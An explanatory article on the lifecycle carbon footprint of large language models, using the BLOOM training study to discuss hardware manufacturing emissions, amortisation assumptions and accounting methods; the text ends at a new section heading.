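# The lifecycle carbon footprint of a large language model: hardware manufacture, idle infrastructure and deployment, with BLOOM as the worked case

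## What a language model's footprint includes, and what the BLOOM study counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its carbon footprint is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted in building and using it. Many published figures cover only the electricity that the chips used during the final training run. A fuller account also includes manufacturing the hardware, keeping idle machines switched on, running the experiments that preceded the final run, and answering users.

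One of the few studies to estimate a language model's lifecycle emissions covers BLOOM, which an international research project trained in France. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) puts the emissions from its final training at 50.5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about twice the amount from the chips' electricity alone.

### Basic terms

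A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it; BLOOM has 176 billion. During training, developers run a very large amount of text through the model, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, and deployment means keeping the model available for that. Training and inference both run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Computing centres measure GPU use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it does useful work.

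Electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A device that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour, so an Nvidia A100, the GPU used to train BLOOM, uses 0.4 kWh in an hour at its rated 400 watts. The warming caused by each kilowatt-hour depends on the power stations that generate it. Power stations and chip factories release several greenhouse gases. To add these together, a carbon footprint converts them into carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), based on how strongly each gas warms the planet over a set period. The BLOOM study uses a period of 100 years and a factor of 25 for methane, so one tonne of methane counts as 25 tonnes of CO2e.

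Operational emissions come from the electricity and fuel that equipment uses while it runs. Embodied emissions come from producing the equipment or the building. *BIRDS* (2026), a paper on the biodiversity effects of serving language models, also counts the transport and disposal of hardware as embodied impact, whereas the BLOOM study limits the term to manufacture. An account has to state which definition it uses, because otherwise a comparison can omit disposal or count it twice without anyone noticing.

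### Life cycle assessment, boundaries and units

The established way to add up such emissions is life cycle assessment (LCA), which industrial ecologists developed for manufactured goods. ISO 14040, *Environmental management* (2006), sets out its principles, and ISO confirmed this edition as current in 2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Environmental Management* (2009), which is openly available. As the standard defines it, an LCA follows a product "from cradle to grave", from the extraction of raw materials through manufacture and use to final disposal.

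A life cycle assessment has four phases. The assessors first set the goal and scope. They then draw up an inventory, which lists the materials and energy that go into the product and the releases that result. In the impact assessment, they convert the inventory into effects such as global warming or damage to water. Finally, in the interpretation phase, they check whether the data are complete and consistent enough to support a conclusion. Work in one phase can lead the assessors to revise another, and they often narrow the scope because of a gap in the inventory, as happened in the BLOOM study.

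Two decisions in the first phase largely determine what the final number means. One is the system boundary, the list of activities and equipment that the account includes. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives a clear example for Jean Zay, the French public supercomputer on which BLOOM was also trained. Its boundary includes the compute nodes, temporary storage, system administration, the protected power supply and the cooling. It excludes the construction and upkeep of the building, which is more than fifty years old, along with maintenance labour and staff activity, citing a lack of data. It treats the transport of equipment as negligible and reports recovered waste heat separately, without subtracting it from the emissions.

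Assessors also choose a functional unit, the quantity of service to which they attribute the impacts. One functional unit in the Lucie assessment is an hour of intensive computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU, including a proportional share of storage, power, cooling and embodied emissions. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, point out that the right unit depends on who wants the information. A developer might choose a set of trained models, while a customer might choose a processed batch of queries.

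BLOOM's total of 50.5 tonnes of CO2e is for one training run. This works out to about 47 grams per GPU-hour over the run's 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or about 138 grams per million tokens (words or pieces of words) over the 366 billion tokens that the model processed in training. All three figures describe the same emissions, but a change of hardware would affect them differently. A newer chip that draws twice the power and works four times as fast could raise the figure per GPU-hour and still lower the figure for the run. A comparison of data centres per GPU-hour is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about models.

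According to the standard, LCA does not predict absolute or precise environmental impacts, because every result is relative to a unit and a boundary. The standard also prescribes no single method. Two competent teams can therefore assess the same model and disagree. In a current example from Fernandez and colleagues, OpenAI and Google have each published an energy figure for using their models, but the underlying workloads are too ambiguous for the figures to be compared.

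### How training electricity came to stand for the whole

The practice of counting only electricity goes back to the first widely read estimate, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Strubell and colleagues trained several language models of the time for up to a day each, sampled the processors' power draw, and took the full training times from the papers that introduced the models. They multiplied average power by training time to get the machines' energy use. They then multiplied this by 1.58, the average ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, and by 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the US average, to estimate emissions.

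For one version of the Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, this gave 192 pounds. For a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries many variants of a model to find a better design, it gave 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) traced how the larger figure spread from a table in an author's tweet to the press, which misreported it as the footprint of training any AI model. When they examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025, 9% still repeated it for language models. Most training runs emit far less than 284 tonnes, but Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about forty times that figure.

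Strubell and colleagues had looked beyond single runs. They went through the logs of a six-month project of their own and found 4,789 training jobs behind one published model. But they counted only the electricity used for computing, with a factor for overheads, and left out the manufacture of the machines and the use of the model after training.

Later work made the equation easier to apply. In the same year Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, released an online calculator that works from the hardware, the length of training and the location of the server. Then Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, gave the method its standard form:

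*kWh = hours of training × number of processors × average watts per processor × PUE ÷ 1,000*

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the overhead ratio that Strubell and colleagues had set at 1.58. Multiplying the energy use, including this overhead, by the emissions per kilowatt-hour gives the footprint. Using details of the actual hardware and data centre cut the estimate for the architecture search by a factor of 88, which shows that generic inputs can greatly distort an estimate even within a narrow boundary.

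Patterson and colleagues covered the operation of computers and data centres but left out fabricating and recycling them. They chose training over inference because its energy use is more isolated and so easier to investigate, although they also wrote that most companies use more energy serving a model than training it. Their example shows how counting only training can make a better design look worse. Training takes 10% of a model's energy and serving takes 90%. A new design needs twice the energy to train but 20% less to serve, so training rises from 10 to 20 units, serving falls from 90 to 72, and the total drops from 100 to 92.

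Even if one stage dominates a model's footprint and the others add little, nobody can know which one it is without at least a rough figure for each, and for most models those figures do not exist. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that inference may account for nearly all of the footprint of the most heavily used models, and that experiments and training may do so for a research model that few people use. But they argue that the footprint of development stays substantial until a model has served billions of requests. The balance between training and inference also keeps changing. "Reasoning" models, for instance, use more computation on each answer to reach results that would otherwise have taken more training.

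### The eight stages, and how many papers study each

"Life cycle" has become a common phrase in papers on AI, but it has no agreed meaning. Some papers use it for training and inference only. The review *From Cradle to Cloud* (May 2026) divides the life of an AI system into eight stages and uses them to sort the literature. It covers 61 works from 2019 to 2025, including journal articles, preprints and a few industry reports, found by searching four scholarly databases in autumn 2025 and following up references. The review assigns each work to every stage that the work analyses in substance.

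| Stage | What it covers | Works, of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | Raw materials, chip fabrication, assembly of servers | 20 |
| Infrastructure construction | Data centre buildings, networks, cooling and backup systems | 25 |
| Dataset creation and preprocessing | Gathering, cleaning, filtering, storing and synthesising training data | 5 |
| Model experimentation and R&D | Trial runs, tuning and comparison of designs before the final run | 8 |
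| Model training | The final run on the full dataset | 31 |
| Post-training adaptation | Fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), compression | 0 |
| Deployment and inference | Keeping the model available and answering requests | 36 |
| End of life and decommissioning | Disposal, recycling or reuse of hardware | 8 |

The counts add up to 133, a little over two stages per work, so a typical life cycle paper covers about a quarter of the stages. Papers now cover inference slightly more often than training, the reverse of the early years.

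Most of the 25 works on infrastructure treat a data centre as a multiplier on electricity, as the PUE formula does, and only a few try to estimate the emissions from its concrete, steel and cooling plant. The zero for post-training means that no work modelled it as a separate stage. Some of the training totals may well include energy for fine-tuning without reporting it separately. The reviewers acknowledge that sorting took judgement, especially where authors used "training" for several activities.

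The counts also don't measure how much carbon is missing. End of life and experimentation have eight works each, but the gaps differ greatly in size. According to the studies the review draws on, disposal usually accounts for a few per cent of AI hardware's climate impact, though much more of its toxicity and metal loss. Experiments can use as much computing as the final training run, or more. Someone with limited time to extend a carbon account would therefore do better to look for data on experiments before data on disposal.

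### The model and the machine

BLOOM came out of BigScience, an open research project that ran from May 2021 to May 2022 and involved more than a thousand researchers. They wanted a large multilingual model that outsiders could download and examine, at a time when companies kept most such models private. They trained it on 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. A French public grant gave them computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the state agency GENCI and operated by IDRIS, the computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS.

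*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes 48 servers, or nodes, with eight A100 GPUs each, for a total of 384 GPUs, plus four spare nodes in case of failures. On average, one or two GPUs failed each week. The final training took 118 days, 5 hours and 41 minutes and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. These figures are consistent, since 384 GPUs running for that long would amount to about 1,090,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% above the reported figure. The same check works for any model whose developer publishes the training duration and number of chips.

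Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat wrote the footprint study. Luccioni, who also contributed to BLOOM, worked at Hugging Face, the company that helped found BigScience. Viguier worked at the chip company Graphcore. Ligozat, a computer scientist at a Paris-Saclay laboratory, brought the method of life cycle assessment, and *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat and Bugeau, 2021) had already shown how to apply it to AI services. Luccioni and colleagues posted a preprint on 3 November 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the article in 2023.

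The study was possible only because the team worked inside the BLOOM project. IDRIS supplied figures on how long it keeps its servers and how heavily it uses them, and the team could measure the cluster's power draw with the nodes off, idle and at work. The team also put its data and code online, so others can redo the calculations.

### What the study set out to do

Luccioni and colleagues write that their goal was "not to hone in on an exact number" but to estimate how much each step contributes to the whole. This fits the standard's caution about precision, and people should use the result accordingly. The finding that electricity for running the training code made up only about half of the total is more informative than the total itself, 50.5 tonnes. But the shares also depend on where the model was trained. French electricity is low in carbon, which makes every operational entry smaller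 and manufacturing's share larger than they would be for the same run on a coal-powered grid.

They also describe the work as the first attempt to estimate the broader footprint of a large language model, including equipment manufacture and deployment. The claim holds for that combination, but five months before the preprint, Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) had published *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, which they called an end-to-end assessment of a project to build Arabic models of up to 13 billion parameters. They counted data storage and transfer, experiments, training, and the researchers' laptops and flights, and added an estimate for future use. They did not count hardware manufacture, because manufacturers released hardly any figures. The Noor total therefore includes flights, which the BLOOM total leaves out, but lacks the manufacture of servers, so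 comparing the two totals is a poor way to judge which project was cleaner.

### What the study counted and what it left out

The 50.5 tonnes cover the final training run and nothing else. In effect, then, the functional unit is one completed run. The total has these parts:

- a share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers and GPUs, in proportion to the time that BLOOM occupied them;
- the electricity that the GPUs used because they were running the training code (dynamic consumption);
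- the electricity that goes into keeping servers switched on without a job, and into the network, storage and cooling around them. The study calls this sum "idle consumption", but it uses the same name for the servers' part alone, so "static consumption" is a safer name for the sum.

The article also covers two pieces of work that this total excludes. One is everything else that BigScience members ran on Jean Zay, such as smaller models, a trial model of 104 billion parameters, evaluation and data processing. The other is an 18-day trial in which the team served BLOOM to users from rented cloud machines. Quoting 50.5 tonnes as BLOOM's footprint without qualification therefore leaves out both the experiments and the model's use.

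The BLOOM study covers the lifecycle from equipment manufacture to deployment. It has no separate entry for raw material extraction and none for disposal, because the team said it lacked the information for a full cradle-to-grave assessment. Some of the manufacturing figures are based on substitute data. The team used the published footprint of a similar server because the manufacturer had not released one for the model used, and it used an outside estimate for the GPUs because Nvidia had not yet disclosed any figures. The team left out emissions from manufacturing network switches, cooling equipment and other supporting hardware because it could not determine what share to attribute to BLOOM.

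The study also left some things out by choice. It calculates dynamic consumption without the servers' CPUs, on the grounds that they use about one-fortieth as much energy as the GPUs. It deducts nothing for carbon offsets or for the heat from Jean Zay that warms part of the Paris-Saclay campus. It excludes staff and travel. It also excludes how people's use of the model changes emissions elsewhere in the economy, which it mentions only as future work. Finally, it assesses only warming, while a complete LCA would also cover water, minerals and toxic releases.

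The manufacturing estimate uses 384 GPUs in 48 nodes and leaves out four more nodes that IDRIS held in reserve throughout the run. Readers can find this omission only by comparing the two BLOOM papers. Counting the reserve nodes in full would add about 8% to the embodied emissions, but that would be right only if other users could not have used them in the meantime, which neither paper reports. Most of the omissions, like this one, make the total too low, though giving no credit for the reused heat makes it too high.

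The two papers also give different totals for training BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues report about 81 tonnes, while the footprint study reports 50.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from idle equipment, which Le Scao and colleagues put at 45 tonnes and the footprint study at 14.6. The 50.5-tonne total appears in both the footprint study's preprint and its journal article, which is the version to cite.

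## Estimating the emissions of making chips and servers

Hardware manufacturing accounts for 11.2 of BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes of CO2e. These emissions occurred in mines, chip factories and assembly plants before the training run, and Luccioni and colleagues had only substitute figures for estimating them. Chipmakers and researchers have since published better figures for AI hardware, which can be used to check the estimate.

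### Where the emissions arise

A fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips by building circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The fab's machines use a lot of electricity, as well as fluorinated gases, some of which escape and trap far more heat than the same weight of CO2. At many fabs, these and other direct emissions are larger than those from purchased electricity, according to a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, a study of Google's AI chips, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite a figure of about 50% for electricity's share of emissions at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's H100. Switching to clean power would therefore leave a large part of a fab's emissions in place.

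Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede (2025), in *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres*, combine the sources in one equation:

*emissions per cm² of working chip = (electricity per cm² × carbon intensity of the fab's electricity + emissions from materials + emissions from gases) ÷ yield*

Yield is the share of dies that work. A faulty die causes the same emissions as a good one, so the good ones have to carry both. Large dies fare worse, because a single defect can ruin the whole piece. Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, a study from the Belgian research institute imec, calculate yield with the Murphy model, a standard formula in which A is the die's area and D the number of defects per square centimetre:

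*yield = ((1 − e^(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²*

At a defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, an 8 cm² die has a yield of 47% and a 2 cm² die has a yield of 82%. A fab would have to process about 17 cm² of silicon for every working 8 cm² die, but less than 10 cm² for four working 2 cm² dies. This is why some designers assemble a processor from several small dies, known as chiplets.

An AI accelerator contains a processor and, in the same package, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each made of many memory dies. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* puts the footprint of a board with eight H100 GPUs at 1,312 kg of CO2e. Memory accounts for 546 kg (42%) of this, the GPUs and other integrated circuits for 332 kg (25%), and heat sinks and other cooling parts for 230 kg (18%). Product assembly adds 8.6%, and the remaining parts and the transport of materials about 7%. Memory dies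 have an even larger share, 53%, in the chiplet GPU that Watson and colleagues modelled, where logic dies account for 28%. Memory also adds to the emissions of making the host server, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerators. Manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled between two generations of Google's machines, and Schneider and colleagues name the tripling of host memory, from 512 to 1,536 GB, as the main reason.

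Packaging, the step that joins the dies, used to be a minor source of emissions, but the imec study shows that it can change the result for a large GPU. Watson and colleagues started from a design resembling AMD's MI300X and doubled its compute dies and memory in two ways. The 2.5D version places the added parts beside the old ones on a larger interposer, a sheet of silicon that wires the dies together. The 3D version stacks the added compute dies on top of the existing ones and uses taller memory stacks. Embodied emissions rose by 141% in the 2.5D version and 89% in the 3D version. Since both designs have twice the resources, emissions per unit of computing power rose by about 20% in the 2.5D version and fell by about 5% in the 3D version.

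Most of the difference comes from waste and the number of parts. The larger interposer has a yield of 43.5%, compared with 58.5% for the 3D version and 65% for the original. Final assembly succeeds 79% of the time in the 2.5D version and 85% in the 3D version, and a failure destroys every good die already in the package. These failures add 27% and 18%, respectively, to the emissions of a finished GPU. The 2.5D version also needs twice as many of the large dies that handle input and output. However, it ran simulated training jobs 6.8% to 13.5% faster. These results come from a model that uses die sizes estimated from public sources and leaves out the losses from thinning memory dies for taller stacks, so the real advantage of 3D may be smaller.

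### Three ways to estimate a product's footprint

The manufacturer has the best access to data. Nvidia collected information from its suppliers on components that make up more than 92% of the H100 board's weight, filled the gaps from databases, and had outside experts review the result. Weight is a weak measure of coverage here, because the memory and chips cause two thirds of the emissions but weigh very little. Google used suppliers' data and lists of every component in its machines, and filled the gaps with its own teardowns. Both companies published their results but not most of the inputs. Google, for example, withheld die sizes and several other specifications of its newer chips.

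Outsiders can instead take a product apart, identify and measure its components, and look up the emissions of each material and process. *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Lees-Perasso, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the French environment agency ADEME, builds on a teardown of Nvidia's A100. According to slides from the GreenDays conference, the project's aims included a detailed inventory of materials, simpler assessments of about ten GPUs, and a model that others could use for further cards. The English edition, *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (ADEME, 2026), reports that the carbon result for the A100 came within 2% of the estimate used for comparison, while results for minerals and metals differed by up to 33%.

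The third approach is to estimate emissions from a few published specifications, above all the area of the chip. This works for products that nobody has taken apart. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, use this formula:

*kg of CO2e per card = 1.97 × GPU die area in cm² + 1.84 × memory in GB + 33.4*

The constant of 33.4 kg covers the circuit board, heat sink, casing and similar parts. The formula gives 123 kg for an A100 with 40 GB of memory, and the ADEME report gives 126 kg. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because Morand and colleagues took the constant and the emissions per area of memory from that same report. For the five other cards in their comparison, the two estimates differ by 13% to 33%.

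Nvidia's figure for the H100 is a more useful comparison. The footprint Nvidia reports for the eight-GPU board works out to 164 kg per GPU, including a share of the board itself. Morand and colleagues calculate 225 kg and describe the results as being of the same magnitude. The totals are closer than the components because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The formula gives 176 kg for memory, where Nvidia reports 68 kg, and 16 kg for the GPU chip, where Nvidia reports 41.5 kg for all the integrated circuits other than memory.

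Part of the gap between the memory estimates seems to come from the choice of card. At 1.84 kg per gigabyte, 176 kg corresponds to 96 GB, but the cards on Nvidia's board have 80 GB each. With 80 GB, the formula gives a total of about 197 kg. The memory estimate is still more than twice Nvidia's figure, perhaps because the formula assumes a fixed memory density from an older manufacturing process. The formula's value for the GPU die comes from Intel processors made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017, and newer processes emit more per square centimetre. In the A100 teardown, by contrast, the GPU accounted for roughly 90% of the combined emissions from the GPU and memory. The formula can estimate the total to within about a third, but it is not reliable enough for a designer to decide whether to cut memory or silicon area.

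Agreement among the newer studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia, Google, and Watson and colleagues all calculated fab emissions with imec's netzero model, which simulates a chip factory process by process. An error in that model would affect all three.

### The calculation for BLOOM

Luccioni and colleagues had none of these results when they made their estimate. They used another HPE model, the ProLiant DL345 Gen10 Plus, as a stand-in for BLOOM's HPE Apollo 6500 servers. Making one ProLiant emits about 2,500 kg of CO2e. Since that figure doesn't include GPUs, they added 150 kg for each A100, which they described as a lower bound.

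To find BLOOM's share, the team spread these amounts over the equipment's working life, a step called amortisation. IDRIS replaces its machines after six years and has them in use 85% of the time, which gives

*6 years × 8,760 hours × 0.85 = 44,676 working hours.*

Each hour of use then carries 2,500 ÷ 44,676 = 0.056 kg for a server and 150 ÷ 44,676 = 0.0034 kg for a GPU. The run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours. With eight GPUs in each server, that is 135,374 server-hours, and the embodied emissions are

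- servers: 135,374 × 0.05596 = 7,575 kg
- GPUs: 1,082,990 × 0.003357 = 3,636 kg
- total: 11,211 kg, or 11.2 tonnes.

The article rounds the GPU rate to 0.003 kg per hour. Multiplying this rounded rate by the number of GPU-hours gives 3.25 tonnes, but the published 3.64 tonnes is correct for the unrounded rate.

Counting hardware lifetimes gives the same result. Dividing the run's GPU-hours and server-hours by a working life of 44,676 hours shows that BLOOM used up the equivalent of 24.2 GPUs and 3.03 servers. Each extra kilogram in the estimate for a GPU therefore adds about 24 kg to BLOOM's footprint, and each extra kilogram for a server adds about 3 kg.

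### Lifetime, use and idle hours

ISO/IEC 21031, the international standard for Software Carbon Intensity, has a general formula for amortisation. Cloud Carbon Footprint's *Embodied Emissions*, the documentation of a free tool for users of cloud computing, sets it out as follows, here with distinct abbreviations:

*M = TE × (TiR ÷ EL) × (RR ÷ ToR)*

M is the share of embodied emissions assigned to a piece of software. TE is the hardware's total embodied emissions, TiR is the time for which the software reserves the hardware, EL is the hardware's expected lifespan, RR is the resources reserved and ToR is the total resources available. Software that reserves two of a server's eight GPUs for one year of the server's five-year lifespan would be assigned 2/8 × 1/5, or 5%, of the server's embodied emissions.

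For BLOOM, the formula gives 9.5 tonnes, 1.7 tonnes less than the study's published figure. By the study's figures, the 48 servers and 384 GPUs have total embodied emissions of 177.6 tonnes, and the run occupied them for about 2,820 of the 52,560 hours in six years. The published figure is higher because Luccioni and colleagues applied a use rate of 85% and divided by working hours instead of calendar hours. This assigned BLOOM a share of the emissions for the time when nobody was using the machines.

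*Measuring IT Carbon Footprint* (2023) raises the open question of who is responsible for the embodied carbon of idle equipment. If every user of Jean Zay followed the standard formula, 15% of the hardware's emissions would be assigned to nobody. The BLOOM study's method leaves none unassigned, so it is the better choice for an account meant to cover everything. But it requires the operator to disclose how heavily its machines are used. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) points out that customers of commercial clouds usually can't observe this.

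*Measuring IT Carbon Footprint* also adds emissions from repair and disposal to those from manufacture, then spreads the total over the equipment's life. Luccioni and colleagues counted neither repair nor disposal. Including disposal would probably change their estimate little, since Schneider and colleagues estimate that recovering materials could offset at most 4% of embodied emissions. There is no basis for estimating repair emissions, because neither BLOOM paper reports how many of the GPUs that failed during training needed replacing.

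The assumed lifetime has a much larger effect. The result is inversely proportional to it, so a life of three years instead of six doubles the 11.2 tonnes to 22.4. Six years is a common assumption, which Google uses for its own machines, but commercial data centres often retire AI hardware after about three years, according to Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026). The result is also inversely proportional to the use rate, so at 50% instead of 85%, BLOOM's embodied emissions would be 19.1 tonnes. A three-year life at 50% use would bring them to 38 tonnes, more than the emissions from the electricity used to run the training code. Anyone reporting embodied emissions should therefore state both assumptions next to the result and, if possible, get the values from the operator.

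### How the GPU and server figures hold up

The 150 kg figure came from Benjamin Davy, who was working at the advertising technology company Teads on a way to estimate the carbon footprint of Amazon's cloud servers. The tool he released, Teads' *EC2 Instances Carbon Footprint Estimator* (2021), came with a warning that it was work in progress and had no warranty. It is now deprecated, and the work continues at Boavizta, a French association that publishes open data on the impacts of computing. Schneider and colleagues point out that the original source called the 150 kg an "arbitrary carbon footprint value". The BLOOM study described this placeholder as a lower bound, which made it sound firmer than it was.

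The estimate of 150 kg per GPU has turned out to be a good guess. ADEME's figure of 126 kg is lower, but it applies to the A100 with 40 GB of memory, and BLOOM trained on the 80 GB version. Adding 40 GB in the formula of Morand and colleagues raises their estimate for the card from 123 to about 197 kg. That may be too high, because their formula gives memory a much larger footprint than Nvidia does. Nvidia's own figure for the H100, the A100's successor, is 164 kg, which puts the 150 kg estimate about 9% lower.

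Google's figures are higher. Schneider and colleagues assessed five generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for AI, and estimated 208 to 585 kg per chip for manufacture and transport, which they describe as 1.5 to 4 times the BLOOM study's value. Their estimate for the TPU v4, which came out in 2020 like the A100, is 366 kg.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each figure includes. Google's figures cover delivery by air and each chip's share of its tray, including the enclosure, main board and cooling. For a machine with eight TPU v5e chips, manufacture emits 2,277 kg and transport another 471 kg, about a fifth as much. Nvidia's figure stops at the factory gate, so the only transport it includes is that of materials, which accounts for less than 1% of the total. It also excludes the rest of the server: the host processors and their memory, the storage,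 the power supplies and the chassis. The 1,312 kg for eight GPUs therefore omits a large part of an eight-GPU server's hardware, and an estimate for the whole server must add a figure for the host.

This host figure matters more for BLOOM than the GPU figure, because the servers account for 7.57 of the 11.2 tonnes. It is also less certain. The DL345, which HPE describes as a single-processor server, is not a host for eight GPUs. Schneider and colleagues cite a review of six published server assessments in which embodied emissions range from 423 to 15,593 kg and average around 3,900 kg. For Google's hosts, without TPUs, they report an average of about 1,200 kg. The total would fall to 7.3 tonnes if BLOOM's servers were like Google's hosts, and rise to 15.5 tonnes if they were like the review's average.

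| Assumption changed | Servers, tonnes | GPUs, tonnes | Total, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BLOOM study) | 7.6 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| GPU at 126 kg (ADEME, A100 with 40 GB) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 10.6 |
| GPU at 197 kg (formula of Morand and colleagues, 80 GB) | 7.6 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| GPU at 366 kg (Google, TPU v4) | 7.6 | 8.9 | 16.4 |
| Server at 1,200 kg (Google's hosts) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Server at 3,900 kg (average of published assessments) | 11.8 | 3.6 | 15.5 |
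| Life of three years | 15.1 | 7.3 | 22.4 |
| Use rate of 50% | 12.9 | 6.2 | 19.1 |

A complete node in the BLOOM study, consisting of a server and eight GPUs, comes to 3,700 kg. Google's complete machines range from 2,300 to 4,672 kg, so the BLOOM total is plausible, though the split between server and GPUs may be wrong. With IDRIS's hardware lifetime and use rate, a fair range for BLOOM's embodied emissions is about 7 to 16 tonnes. These figures exclude network equipment, which the BLOOM study left out. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede estimate networking at 6% of the servers' embodied carbon, which would add about 0.7 tonnes.

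For newer hardware, 150 kg is too low. Morand and colleagues applied their formula to 174 workstation cards that Nvidia released between 2013 and 2024, and found that manufacturing emissions grew from around 50 kg to around 200 kg per card. Memory capacity grew fastest, by about 30% a year. Nvidia reports 2,274 kg for the HGX B200, its eight-GPU board from the generation after the H100. That is 284 kg per GPU, 73% more than for the H100, and memory accounts for almost half of it. Sales have grown even faster than the footprint per card. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes, with a range of 430,000 to 1,074,000.

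The new chips also do more work. According to Nvidia, embodied emissions per exaflop (here, a billion billion calculations) fell from 0.66 grams on the H100 board to 0.50 grams on the B200 board. Google reports much higher figures, which fell from 114 grams for its TPU v4i to 38 grams for the TPU v6e. Nvidia's figures match what a board would achieve by running at its theoretical top speed without a break for about four years. Google divided by the calculations its machines actually carried out, and included the host and the data centre building. Each set of figures can therefore be used to follow one company's progress, but not to compare an H100 with a TPU.

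### Embodied emissions as a sunk cost

Some researchers object to counting embodied emissions in day-to-day decisions. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (2024) applies the economic principle that costs nobody can recover should not influence later decisions. The emissions from making a server have already occurred by the time a data centre assigns it a job, and no assignment can undo them. A scheduling program that tries to minimise the sum of embodied and operational emissions can therefore make the wrong choice.

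Including manufacturing emissions when choosing between two existing servers can lead to higher emissions, because the manufacturing emissions stay the same whichever server runs the job. Suppose a job's electricity would emit 100 grams on an older server and 80 grams on a newer one, and its share of manufacturing emissions would be 10 and 40 grams respectively. The older server has the lower total, 110 grams against 120, but running the job there would emit 20 grams more.

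The argument is right for scheduling, and it also applies to BLOOM's 11.2 tonnes. If the servers were already installed at Jean Zay, the decision to train BLOOM on them did not cause those emissions at the time. The 11.2 tonnes are BLOOM's share of the emissions from making servers bought earlier. Cancelling the run would have avoided manufacturing emissions only if lower demand had led the centre to buy fewer servers or replace them later.

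Purchases are different because a buyer can still prevent the manufacturing emissions. This favours keeping working GPUs, whose manufacturing emissions have already occurred, over replacing them. However, older GPUs can emit more per token. Cao and colleagues ran language models for a year on 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, three generations older than the B200. On a grid with average carbon intensity, such a system can emit about four times as much per token as current hardware for a model with 8 billion parameters, and over 40 times as much for one with 70 billion. Reuse makes sense mainly where electricity is very low in carbon.

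*Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* accepts that emissions from making existing hardware shouldn't affect scheduling, because they have already occurred, but notes that a metric without embodied emissions gives no credit for buying less hardware or hardware with a smaller footprint. *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (2023) adds that counting these emissions gives operators a reason to choose cleaner suppliers and keep equipment longer, and prevents companies from hiding emissions by moving them from their own operations into their purchases. The case for counting them gets stronger as electricity gets cleaner. Schneider and colleagues calculate that if Google matched 90% of its electricity use with carbon-free power hour by hour, operation would cause only about 40% of a TPU v6e's lifetime emissions, and hardware and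 buildings would cause the rest.

*On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* also argues that adding embodied and operational emissions gives a meaningless number. One company's operational emissions are the embodied emissions of its customers, and of their customers in turn, so the same tonne appears in many accounts. The post on Computer Architecture Today replies that this problem comes from adding up different companies' totals, which the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for corporate reporting, says not to do. The reply holds for BLOOM. Its 50.5 tonnes include the chip factory's electricity once, through the hardware, and Jean Zay's electricity once, through the training run. Emissions would be double-counted only if someone added BLOOM's total to the emissions that HPE, Nvidia and TSMC report.

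Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, corporate reports also count all emissions from making a machine in the year the company buys it, instead of spreading them over the machine's life. By the BLOOM study's figures, a company would report 177.6 tonnes for the 48 servers and their GPUs in the year it bought them and nothing for the next five years. Schneider and colleagues give this accounting rule as the main reason hardware manufacture made up about 32% of Google's reported emissions in 2023, compared with about 25% of the lifetime emissions of its AI machines. A company that is expanding quickly reports a lot of new hardware relative to the electricity it uses that year, so the manufacturing share in its annual report is too high to use for a single model.

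## Measuring the electricity of a training run, including idle machines

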